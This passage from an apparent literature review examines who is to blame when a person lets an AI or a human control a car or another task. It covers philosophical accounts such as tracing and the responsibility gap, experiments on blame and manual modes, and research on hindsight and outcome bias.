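Others take a similar position. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, reports his opponent King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains the person's responsibility in these cases. Agule, in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, argues that an ordinary account of responsibility already gives the right verdicts and that tracing adds some wrong ones. Goldberg and colleagues doubt that German courts need the doctrine for crimes of negligence, because the earlier carelessness already breaches a duty of care.

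This is the better account for decisions about control. Tracing is attractive in Jeff's case because it seems to capture the cruelty of his later actions, which is left out if we blame him only for his teenage decision. Blaming Jane only for her decision leaves out nothing comparable, because the car's mistake doesn't express any attitude of hers.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes a machine does harm even though nobody chose badly. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that learning machines would make this a general problem. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is held responsible for what it does. But neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave, so Matthias thought that neither could be responsible for its behavior. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional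 ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

Whether a person is responsible depends a lot on what they must be able to predict. Nobody knows which Waymo trip will go wrong, but the company's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, so people can know roughly how often trips do. A system's error rate may be enough to show whether the choice to put it in control was sound or reckless. *In the loop, out of sync*, a study of how people assign blame for AI errors, cites Köhler and colleagues for the related view that familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that even a real gap would not necessarily be a problem.

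These replies don't cover every case. A self-driving car may run a red light and kill someone even though its makers tested it properly and its user had good reason to trust it. There may then be nobody to blame, although people would blame a human driver who did the same thing. The gap is narrower than Matthias feared, because an insurer can still compensate the victim's family and the manufacturer can explain what happened. But the family may reasonably want more than money and an explanation.

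### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that there is always someone to blame, the person who started the machine. He imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a human presses a button. One day the robots find a part missing, and instead of halting they improvise a substitute and build a different car from the one intended. In his view, the robots were carrying out a program that included the ability to adapt, and did not decide anything.

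Calderonio answers the objection that people respond to triggers too by arguing that someone whose alarm clock goes off can stay in bed, whereas a program cannot refuse to start. Code that made it refuse at random would not help, he argues, because the refusal would still come from the programmer. He then considers a standard example from the debate about the gap, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. Calderonio argues that the commander had control, because he could have left the weapon off, and enough knowledge, because he knew that such a weapon might make errors.

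This is a good argument for making the commander answerable, but it doesn't establish that he is to blame. Calderonio stresses that without the button nothing would have happened, but the same is true of the cyclist's decision to go out that evening. Unlike the cyclist, Jane knowingly exposed other people to a risk. However, she knew only in general terms that "it may make errors", and she would have known that about the safest car on the road. Calderonio at first says that holding the person entirely responsible for the improvised car "may be too much", though he concludes that whoever presses the button assumes full responsibility.

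It can also be hard to identify a decision to put the machine in control. On the King Air flight over Colorado, the emergency system engaged by itself. Somebody must have installed it, but onlookers were arguing about the pilots' decision to leave it engaged, which came after it had already taken control.

### A duty to intervene, or a duty to pay

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider whether users should have a duty to watch the traffic and intervene to prevent accidents while the car drives itself. They accept this duty only if users have a real chance of succeeding, because publicly saying that someone killed a person through inattention, when he had no chance to prevent it, would be a kind of defamation. Whether the duty is fair therefore depends partly on how quickly drivers can react. The duty would also remove much of the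 car's benefit, since users could not sleep on the way home and people who cannot drive could not use the car alone.

They then turn to cars whose users have no duty to intervene. These users still expose others to risk by travelling, so it may be fair to make them pay for the harm. But the user whose car hits someone has done nothing that thousands of others didn't do on the same day. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore reject charging each user for his own car's accidents, and prefer to spread the cost over all users through a tax or compulsory insurance. They start from much the same thought as Calderonio, that using the machine means knowingly taking a risk, but they hold users responsible only for the risk, and only financially.

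### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't open. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. *In the loop, out of sync* summarises the first, the tracking condition, as requiring that the system reliably respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive. For example, a car does this when it slows down for a ball rolling into the street because a child may follow. The second, the tracing condition, requires that the system's behaviour trace back to at least one person who understands the system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects.

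A system can meet both conditions when nobody is holding the wheel, and a car can fail both when somebody is. Tracing also works differently here than in Dan's case, where it leads back to the person whose act did the harm. An engineer who knows how the system handles poor light can satisfy the condition even if Jane has no idea. That suits a theory of who should control machines, but on its own it is little help in judging whether Jane chose well.

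*In the loop, out of sync* tested whether ordinary people assign blame along these lines. The researchers described an AI triage tool that wrongly rated a patient as low priority, after which the patient died. In the first experiment, with 260 participants, the nurse's responsibility differed little between having to approve each decision and having to step in only when necessary, but taking her out of the process altogether made a large difference. The second experiment, with 520 participants, varied whether the system met the two conditions. When it did not, participants put more responsibility on the IT staff and the hospital's board, though the effects were modest. The nurse's share did not change significantly, even though she had been given a badly designed system.

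### Safer with fewer options

Designers can make oversight safer by removing options that would cause a crash, but this also leaves the overseer with fewer choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied the effect of limiting choices with 274 people who watched an autonomous delivery drone get into ten critical situations. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or only one to choose from, while others could choose from all six.

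Participants with a single option chose correctly more often than everyone else and felt less responsible for crashes. The researchers found no significant difference on either measure among participants with two, four or six options. So removing options improved performance only when it left nothing to choose, and it is then hard to see what purpose the human serves. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers could add pseudo-choices, which are useless options that make the overseer appear to have made the decision. The option to reject every action was probably one of these, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

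The study measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants answered the questionnaire right afterwards. Those with several options felt more responsible than those with one, although nobody could have prevented that crash. Some may have been thinking of avoidable mistakes in earlier rounds. Still, if an organisation relies on its overseers' sense of responsibility, they may accept blame for things they could not have changed.

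### Where the views agree and divide

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks that blame requires a real alternative, but they disagree about what counts as one. Calderonio thinks it is enough that the person could have left the machine off. Faas and colleagues require the overseer to have a meaningful choice among actions that could prevent the harm. What counts as a real alternative should depend on what the person is accused of. Jane could have left the car switched off, which is a real alternative if she is accused of letting it drive, but not if she is accused of failing to save the cyclist.

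The accounts also differ on when the person must be able to act. Tracing, Tiffany's account and the start button argument require this ability when the person makes the choice, while Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's duty to intervene requires it when the harm is about to happen. A driver who cannot react in time may therefore have to answer for engaging the system or for no longer paying attention, but not for failing to brake.

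The sharpest disagreement is over how much a person must have been able to know about the risk, and courts are as divided on this as philosophers. Goldberg and colleagues describe a Dutch case from 2008 in which a man committed an assault during a psychosis brought on by cannabis. He had never reacted to it that way before, but the court held that he could have known that cannabis carries some risk. Canada's amended law requires that a reasonable person could have foreseen both the extreme intoxication and the danger to others. By the Dutch standard, almost anyone who switches on an autopilot has had enough warning. The Canadian standard is fairer to users, who seldom know more about a system's weaknesses than its manufacturer chooses to tell them.

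Few of these writers discuss whether the person had a fair opportunity to refuse the role. Calderonio comes closest, noting that under the law of delegation, someone who delegates a task normally passes on responsibility too, unless he forces the other party to accept. Calderonio uses this to argue that machines, which cannot refuse, never take over responsibility from people. The principle applies equally well when a machine's task passes to a person. Jane could have turned down Alan's offer to drive. An employee who would lose her job by refusing to supervise an automated system is much less free to refuse, and a driver who gets control back two seconds before an obstacle cannot refuse at all.

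## Do people judge the choice by imagining the other party in control?

Psychologists have studied how ordinary observers decide whether to blame Jane for letting the car drive. Plausibly, they imagine her driving and ask whether she would have done better. If so, their blame should depend on what they think would have happened if she had driven, even when what she knew and did stays the same.

### Taking a ball out of the scene

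This idea comes from research on much simpler events. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, studied how people judge collisions between balls. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. According to their model, people decide whether A caused this by replaying the scene in their heads with A taken out. Nobody can say exactly where B would have gone, so the model runs the replay many times with small random variations and counts how often the outcome changes:

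$$\text{causal judgment} = \Pr(\text{different outcome} \mid \text{what happened, with A removed}).$$

This probability is close to 0 if B was heading for the gate anyway, and close to 1 if B was heading for the wall. The researchers also compared pairs of events in which the same thing happened but what would have happened without A differed. Participants' causal judgments differed greatly between the paired events.

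It also matters when people imagine the alternative. In *What would have happened?*, Gerstenberg (2022) compared counterfactuals, which people form after seeing balls collide, with hypotheticals, which they form beforehand. Causal judgments closely matched the counterfactuals, but the hypotheticals did not predict them. If people think about drivers as they think about balls, they will judge Jane's choice using what they have learned since she made it.

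But drivers act on what they know. Gerstenberg's *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* describes how the model extends to people who help or hinder one another. To judge Jane this way, an observer must consider what she believed as well as what would have happened.

### Jane's commute on a grid

In 2024, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran an experiment that combines both considerations in one model. Their simulated town is an eight-by-eight grid. The car starts in the bottom left corner and must reach Jane's workplace in the top right before time runs out. It moves one square at a time, and a congested square holds it up for ten steps. Jane knows about the closures and where traffic tends to build up, but only the AI has information on which of those places are congested today. Neither can detect an unexpected obstacle, such as an accident, until the car is next to it.

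Once, at a random moment, the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way. If the AI is driving, it asks her to confirm that it should continue, and if she is driving, it offers to take over. Whoever she picks stays in control until the car arrives or time runs out.

The simulated Jane estimates her chance of arriving on time with each driver. She can learn from watching the AI, because a detour suggests it has information about a traffic jam. She usually, but not always, makes the choice that looks better to her, and the model gives a probability for each choice.

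Let $E$ be the probability that she would have made the other choice, given her beliefs, and let $S$ be the probability that they would have arrived on time if she had. The human's responsibility for being late is then

$$r_H = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 E + \alpha_3 S + \alpha_4 E S,$$

where the researchers estimate the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$ from participants' ratings. $E$ is an ex ante measure, which is high when the other choice looked better at the time. $S$ is ex post, since it depends on jams and accidents that Jane may not have known about. The last term allows each of them to matter more when the other is high.

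The equation for the AI is different because the AI only asks the question and Jane decides:

$$r_{AI} = \beta_1 + \beta_2 D S_{AI} + \beta_3 (r_{\max} - r_H).$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the AI drove at all and 0 if it didn't, and $S_{AI}$ is the probability that they would have arrived on time without the AI's help. The last term increases the AI's responsibility as the human's responsibility falls further below the maximum, $r_{\max}$. So the equation covers the AI's responsibility for taking part. The experiment can't show how people would blame an AI that decided for itself who should drive.

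Fifty people watched 16 commutes online, all of which ended with Jane late for work. After each one, they rated how responsible the human and the AI were, on scales from 0 to 100. The commutes formed eight pairs. Both commutes in a pair had the same routes, decisions and results, but the congestion differed, so the other choice would have got Jane to work on time in only one of them. The researchers flipped one map in each pair so that participants wouldn't recognise it.

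Jane had the same reasons for her choice in both cases in a pair, so anyone who judged her only on those reasons should have given her the same rating both times. The actual result was also the same, so outcome bias can't explain a difference between the two ratings.

### What the participants blamed Jane for

On average, participants rated Jane 6.48 points more responsible when the other choice would have worked. The 95% interval (−0.75 to 13.78) includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that people blame someone more for this reason, although a small increase is more plausible than a decrease. Participants varied a lot. Many raised their ratings, but some gave Jane the same rating or a slightly lower one.

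On average, they did hold her more responsible when her choice was wrong given what she believed. The researchers also estimated that the difference within pairs was 7.27 points larger after wrong choices, but the interval, from −5.67 to 22.94, again includes zero.

The full model nevertheless predicted Jane's average rating in each commute well, with a correlation of 0.83. A simple model based on how long she drove had a correlation of only 0.38, or 0.54 when it also included the number of obstacles. These results seem to be strong evidence that people imagine the other driver in control, but Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the parts of their model separately, by checking how well each version predicted ratings it had not been fitted to.

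| What the model uses to predict Jane's rating | Score relative to the best model (standard error) | Participants it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| $E$, $S$ and their product (full model) | 0 | 3 |
| $E$ and $S$, without their product | −2.4 (2.6) | 7 |
| $E$ only (how good the other choice looked) | −5.0 (3.6) | 11 |
| The product of $E$ and $S$ only | −27.5 (8.0) | 5 |
| How long Jane drove | −46.3 (11.1) | 21 |
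| $S$ only (whether the other choice would have worked) | −54.8 (10.5) | 3 |

The model that uses only $E$ does almost as well as the full model, and the one that uses only $S$ does worst. The full model therefore seems to succeed mostly because it includes how good the other choice looked to Jane at the time. This result is closer to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's ex ante measure of blameworthiness than to the experiments with balls, in which judgments depended on what would have happened.

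Even this doesn't describe everyone. The judgments of the largest group, 21 of the 50 participants, were best described by how long Jane drove, so this group may not have been judging her choice at all.

Time in control was also the best predictor of blame for the AI, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for the researchers' model. However, the AI's ratings didn't vary much between commutes, so this correlation reflects fairly small differences. The AI's average rating was the same whether Jane had chosen well or badly, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that any responsibility she doesn't bear goes to the AI.

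### The price of a manual mode

In that experiment Jane always had a choice. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had a choice with people who did not. A manual mode lets a person take control from an otherwise autonomous system. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes each of their studies.

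In the first study, researchers offered 97 Americans a choice between two self-driving cars, one of which had a manual mode and cost 10% more. They explained that autonomous cars drove more safely than people, arrived sooner and suffered less wear. Most participants still wanted the manual mode.

In the next study, 136 Norwegians read about someone who owns a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it also had a manual mode but that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Participants rated how responsible the owner was, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer were.

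Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions, but held it less liable when the car had a manual mode than when it didn't. The researchers found the same pattern among people whose cars could partly drive themselves, such as Tesla owners.

Three more studies extended the finding beyond driving. In one, a robot surgeon mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour and the patient dies. In another, an AI radiologist overlooks an early cancer. In the third, a financial planner leaves a widow's money to a stock-picking program, which puts all of it into a company that goes bankrupt hours later. In each case, a manual mode increased blame for the human and reduced the liability of the manufacturer or hospital, though this remained higher than the human's. Dinerstein reports the direction of these effects but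 not their size.

The manufacturer's liability may be lower simply because a manual mode makes the owner a more suitable target for blame, not because people think better of the manufacturer. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that blaming one party more went with blaming the other less, whether the parties were humans or machines.

### Two explanations for the extra blame

In the last study, the researchers tried to explain why a manual mode has this effect. They had 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injures a child. They varied whether the car had a manual mode and whether its AI was as likely as a human driver to make mistakes or less likely. A manual mode increased blame for the human even when the AI was safer.

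Arnestad and colleagues tested two beliefs that might link the manual mode to blame. One is that the owner helped to cause the accident (perceived causation), and the other is that things would have gone differently if the owner had acted differently (counterfactual thinking). A manual mode increased both beliefs, and both were associated with more blame. The researchers connect this with *actio libera in causa*, the legal counterpart of tracing.

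The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about a car with or without a manual mode, but they didn't randomly assign beliefs about causation. Anger with the owner may lead someone to say that the owner caused the accident.

Arnestad and colleagues suggest that participants who blame a person for using the safer driver accept that the AI is safer in general but think the human could have done better in that particular moment. The participants may be right about that moment, but that doesn't make using the AI a bad choice. In the earlier example with invented crash rates, the human would have avoided a quarter of the crashes that the AI had, even though the AI was safer overall.

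The researchers also say that the effect occurs when the person lacks the time or ability to take control. The person can then be blamed only for the earlier decision to let the AI drive, which was reasonable if the AI was the safer driver.

In the stories, an owner with a manual mode chose the AI before the crash and may also seem able to take over during it. It is therefore hard to tell whether any extra blame from participants was for choosing the AI, for failing to take over, or simply for seeming to have more control.

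### Passengers with nothing to steer

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) removed the possibility of stepping in by using driverless cars with no steering wheel or pedals. In seven experiments, six in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 participants in total, a vehicle injures a pedestrian. The person using the vehicle cannot control it and is either the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

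In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the person riding in the vehicle and another party. The other party was the manufacturer for the private driverless car, the manufacturer and the operator for the driverless taxi, and the driver for the ordinary taxi. Across the five comparable experiments combined, participants assigned owners of driverless cars 1.07 standard deviations more responsibility than ordinary taxi passengers, and driverless taxi passengers 0.67 more. These are large differences for people who were only passengers. They appeared even when participants imagined themselves in the vehicle, although people usually judge themselves more leniently.

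The researchers first suspected that participants mistakenly thought users of driverless cars had some control, but participants in both countries gave all three kinds of passenger similar ratings for control. A further experiment supported the explanation that people expect users of driverless cars to foresee what might happen. Differences in foreseeability accounted for only part of the extra responsibility attributed to them.

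That suggests people were blaming the decision to use a driverless car. It raises the same problem as Fischer and Tognazzini's reply to Vargas, because anyone who takes an ordinary taxi can also foresee that it might hit somebody. Participants may have assumed that driverless cars are more dangerous, so blaming someone more for using one would make sense to them, whether or not the assumption is true.

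One of the experiments is difficult to explain this way. In it, the person has called the vehicle with an app and is waiting for it when it hits the pedestrian. Someone waiting for a driverless taxi has already chosen it, just as a passenger has. Yet participants held that person about as responsible as someone waiting for an ordinary taxi. Only the owner of a private driverless car was still held more responsible than the ordinary taxi customer, by 0.70 points out of ten.

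Being in the vehicle seems to affect blame, even when the person inside can do nothing. Waiting outside made more difference than it should have if choosing a driverless taxi were the main reason for blame. In the main version of the story, the owner was also looking at a phone just before the collision, which may have seemed careless although the owner had nothing to do. Ownership probably also matters, since the owner got more blame than the taxi customers even while waiting.

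The ordinary taxi also has a human driver to blame, whereas the driverless vehicles have only companies. Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern when participants rated each party separately instead of dividing ten points among them, so the scoring method didn't cause it. But people might still blame a passenger less when they can blame a human driver instead.

### Imagining another driver or another chooser

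An observer can imagine Jane's trip going differently in two ways. They can imagine a different driver, or they can imagine someone else in Jane's position and ask whether that person would also have let Alan drive.

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied how the availability of a replacement affects responsibility. They described a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the carpenter who helped had been unavailable, the villagers would have asked the others one by one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that carpenter $i$ would have said yes. The probability of finding a replacement is then

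$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If three other carpenters are each available 75% of the time, the chance that at least one is available is 98%. If each is available only 25% of the time, the chance is 58%. The model predicts that people will hold someone less responsible the easier that person was to replace.

Three experiments, with 100 participants each, supported this. Half the participants judged craftspeople and half judged gears in a machine, with similar results. But the effects were small. A craftsperson with four replacements got an average of 63.3 points out of 100 when all four were likely to be available, and 69.5 when all four were likely to be busy. In the first experiment, a model that ignored replacements best described 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople. As in the study of Jane's commutes, many people seem to care mainly about what actually happened.

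These experiments involved only successes. For failures, Wu and Gerstenberg predict that people will blame someone less if another person would probably have done the same harm. If so, Alan should get less blame for a crash that Jane would have had too, and Jane should get less blame for choosing him, because her choice made no difference. Imagining the other driver in control can therefore change blame for the driving and blame for the choice in the same direction.

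Imagining someone else in Jane's place instead tests whether her choice was reasonable. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that courts use both kinds of comparison in negligence cases. Jurors may ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place to decide whether the defendant was careless, and apply the but-for test to decide whether the carelessness caused the harm. Someone answering "how responsible is the human?" on a single scale can use either comparison or mix them.

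### Blame for the choice, or for having one?

In Wu and Gerstenberg's third experiment, a model based on replacements predicted ratings much better than the theory of counterfactual potency, which Petrocelli and colleagues proposed in 2011. The theory multiplies how easy an alternative is to imagine by how likely it is that the alternative would have changed the outcome. It is one version of the idea that people don't judge the choice of controller itself, and that blame rises whenever a better alternative is easy to imagine. The product of $E$ and $S$ in the study of Jane's commutes is a similar quantity, and it also predicted ratings poorly on its own.

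That study gives the best evidence that people blame the choice itself. Jane could have chosen differently in every commute, so having an alternative can't explain why her rating was higher when she chose badly. But good and bad choices occurred on different maps, and something else about those maps may have affected the ratings. The carefully matched pairs tested only the effect of whether the other choice would have worked, and that effect was uncertain.

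A general rise in blame is harder to rule out in the manual mode studies, because they compare people who had an alternative with people who didn't. The driverless taxi studies don't rule it out either, since passengers could always have travelled some other way.

A better test would give every car the same manual mode and vary whether the owner chose the autonomous mode, an employer required it, or the car started in it by default. If people are blaming the choice, the owner should get less blame when the employer made it, but if blame depends only on how easily people can imagine the owner driving, the owner should get about the same amount. Researchers could also vary whether the manual mode was available during the trip or only before departure, which would separate blame for choosing the AI from blame for failing to take over. Participants could rate the choice and the driving separately.

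### How language models assign responsibility

Language models may judge such cases differently from people. In *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked ten models to assign credit or blame to two contestants trying to lift a box. Each contestant applies a force equal to their strength multiplied by their effort, which is the percentage of that strength they use. They lift the box if their combined force is at least its weight. In one example, both contestants have a strength of 5, but one makes a 20% effort and the other 60%, so their combined force is 4, too little to lift a box that weighs 5.

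The researchers compared the language models' answers with earlier results from people, using seven explanations of how someone might assign responsibility. People's answers best fit an explanation that combined how hard the contestants tried with how much harder they could have tried. Most of the language models' answers best fit an explanation based on force alone.

Suppose a lift fails after one contestant, with a strength of 10, makes a 30% effort and another, with a strength of 3, tries as hard as possible. Most people would blame the stronger one, who could easily have done more. A judge who considers only force would blame them equally, because both applied a force of 3.

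People and language models differed mainly in how they judged failures. When the lift succeeded, even the small models gave answers similar to people's. Larger models came closer to people's judgments of failures, but force usually still explained the models' answers best.

Xiang and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. The contestants in their study also never decide who should lift the box. Still, the models failed where a judge has to consider what somebody could have done, and a judge who overlooks that may also overlook Jane's decision to let Alan drive.

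## Does a bad outcome make a sound choice look careless?

In the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, all of Jane's commutes ended the same way. But in ordinary life, people usually ask who should have been driving only after something has gone wrong. If a bad result makes any decision look worse, people who chose reasonably but were unlucky will often seem careless.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

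Suppose Jane lets the AI drive and the car crashes. An observer with hindsight bias now thinks a crash was likely all along, because knowing that an event happened makes it seem more foreseeable. An observer with outcome bias accepts that a crash was unlikely, but still thinks Jane decided badly because the car crashed.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) sought to isolate the effect of outcomes by telling participants the odds. Twenty students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On average, the students rated this decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They had all the information that the physician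 had, so the patient's death gave them no new information about the decision.

Each student saw both versions of each case at different points in the list, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by showing each of 692 people only one version. Ratings of decision quality differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between success and failure, which is a large gap. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

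Baron and Hershey also asked about monetary gambles, and participants rated a gambler's thinking as better when the option not chosen turned out badly. By the same logic, letting the AI drive should look wiser if the human would have crashed too. Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Jane's commutes and got an uncertain result. But Baron and Hershey's participants knew how the other option had turned out, whereas someone judging Jane has to imagine it.

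The classic demonstration of hindsight bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. A false ending had the same effect: students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and in every one, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they had not known the outcome, and they overestimated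 what they would have known.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this work and two failed ones. The successful one had 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures may be the same study, since their titles are so similar.

Hindsight bias is a particular problem when someone had to choose between two controllers. In the earlier example, the AI would crash on 2% of trips and the human on 5%. If an observer raises the AI's figure to 6% after a crash, they will conclude that Jane picked the worse driver. The crash doesn't prompt them to raise the human's figure too, because the human wasn't driving.

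### From harm to blame

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń studied how bad outcomes lead to blame in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first, 169 Americans read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends money on the workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings, killing a worker and his two children.

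Participants who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had less reason to rule one out. They also blamed her more and agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, the study's measure of negligence. These differences ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 standard deviations.

The researchers then tested which judgments might explain the others. The pattern best fitted a chain in which harm makes the danger seem more foreseeable, which makes the person seem more negligent and therefore more to blame. After accounting for the intermediate steps, they found no significant direct effect of harm on blame. By contrast, about two-thirds of harm's effect on punishment was direct. People apparently think someone deserves more punishment when children have died, whatever the risk was beforehand.

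An analysis like this can't establish the order of the steps, since someone who is already angry with Ms Russel may call the flood predictable to justify the anger. Another of the experiments provides better evidence because it controlled perceived risk directly, by telling all participants that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The outcome then no longer had a significant effect on perceived probability or negligence, as we would expect if perceived risk makes Ms Russel seem negligent. A smaller effect on blame remained (0.38 standard deviations), so hindsight bias is probably not the whole explanation.

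Kneer and Skoczeń found much the same with a story about a man who speeds through an intersection to test a newly repaired car. Neither story involves a choice of controller, but leaving out a precaution resembles leaving a machine in charge, because in both cases the person accepts a risk that usually causes no harm. After a crash, people would reason in the same way that the AI was always likely to fail, so Jane should have known, and so she is to blame.

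### The puzzle of moral luck

Two people drive home drunk. A child stumbles in front of one car and dies, while the other driver encounters no one. Many philosophers think we are inclined to blame the first driver more, even though we also believe people are responsible only for what they can control. This conflict is called the puzzle of moral luck.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, asked whether people have both intuitions. In their stories, Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old standing by a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns and Beth's is fine. People who read about only one mother blamed Anna more than Beth. But when 95 people read both stories, 87% blamed the mothers equally and 64% thought they deserved the same punishment.

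Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle doesn't arise, since most people lose one of the two intuitions when they compare the cases. A philosopher could reply that a majority can be wrong about what Anna deserves. Even so, the finding is relevant to how people judge decisions about control. It suggests that most people who blame Jane more because of a crash would reject doing so if they compared her with a luckier driver, but would be less troubled about punishing her more.

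### Investing alone or through an algorithm

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, looked for outcome bias in judgments of people who could hand a decision to an algorithm. An earlier version in Ismagilova's thesis, *Human technology interaction* (2023), gives the details. The experiment had 901 participants from the UK. One participant, the agent, managed money belonging to another, the principal. The agent could put none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it into a risky asset. With probability 1/3 the asset gained 250%, and otherwise it lost everything put into it, so the expected gain on each pound was

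$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2.5 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx 0.167.$$

Agents could choose the amount themselves or leave it to an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or punished the agent by up to 50 points. Half of the principals did this before the result came in and half afterwards.

Principals who didn't know the result gave an average of 20.6 points. Those who knew the investment had succeeded gave 11.8 more, and those who knew it had failed gave 9.2 less. The gap between success and failure was 21 points, although a random draw decided which one occurred.

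The bias appeared whether agents had chosen the amount themselves or used the algorithm, and Ismagilova found no significant difference between the two. The penalty for failure was 2.1 points smaller for agents who had decided alone, but with a standard error of 5.3, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 points smaller to 8 points larger. That range is as wide as the bias itself, so the experiment can't show that the bias is equally strong in both cases. At the two highest stakes, principals punished agents who had invested alone and lost, which made Ismagilova suspect that an algorithm offers some protection when the stakes are high. However, only 73 of the agents invested that much, and the differences at those levels were not significant.

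*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that after bad outcomes, participants judged people who had delegated to a machine less harshly than people who had delegated to another human. This doesn't conflict with Ismagilova's result, because Ismagilova's agents could not delegate to a human.

Agents didn't seem to expect protection from blame. About half used the algorithm, and this proportion was almost the same whether or not the principal would know the result before judging them.

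Two features of the design make it an easy case. The algorithm only drew at random from amounts that human agents had picked in an earlier session, so it was neither better nor worse than a person, and nobody could call an agent careless for using it. In a car, an observer mainly has to judge which driver is safer. The principals were also judging what had happened to their own money, so some may have shared their good luck with the agent, or taken out their disappointment on the agent, without thinking the decision itself was better or worse.

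### Investigators and judges

We might expect people who judge accidents for a living to resist these biases. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three accounts of hospital incidents, each with an investigation's findings. The participants were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 patient safety experts. The events and findings stayed the same, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death.

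On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the staff's responsibility at an average of 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. This difference is small. A rise nearly twice as large, 0.50, was associated with having been a victim of an incident or having a close relative who was one. The outcome had a clearer effect on what participants recommended. They could select up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive, and they chose a punitive one 42 times when there was little or no harm and 67 times when the patient died.

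Experts held staff less responsible overall than non-experts did, and the outcome affected their judgments less. But 10 of the 41 experts still chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with 6 after little or no harm.

Participants rated the incidents' avoidability at about 4 out of 5, whatever the outcome. This doesn't fit the chain from hindsight to blame very well, because hindsight should have made the worst incidents seem the most avoidable. The ratings may have been the same because every version included an incident and an investigation that had already listed what went wrong, so everything looked avoidable from the start. The remaining effect of the outcome on blame was closer to pure outcome bias. Crash investigators usually also begin with a list of things that somebody could have done differently.

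Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) found that judges, too, show hindsight bias when they assess negligence. Kneer and Skoczeń also cite studies in which a more serious outcome affected whether legal experts in France and Germany thought someone had acted intentionally or knowingly. They mention a study by Tobia as a possible exception.

### What reduces the effect

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In a mock-jury experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), a warning about hindsight made no significant difference to how many participants found the defendant liable. Kneer and Skoczeń report that Pohl and Hell (1996) also failed to reduce the bias by explaining it to participants. These results fit Fischhoff's finding that people can't tell how much the outcome has changed their view, since people can't correct for a distortion they don't notice.

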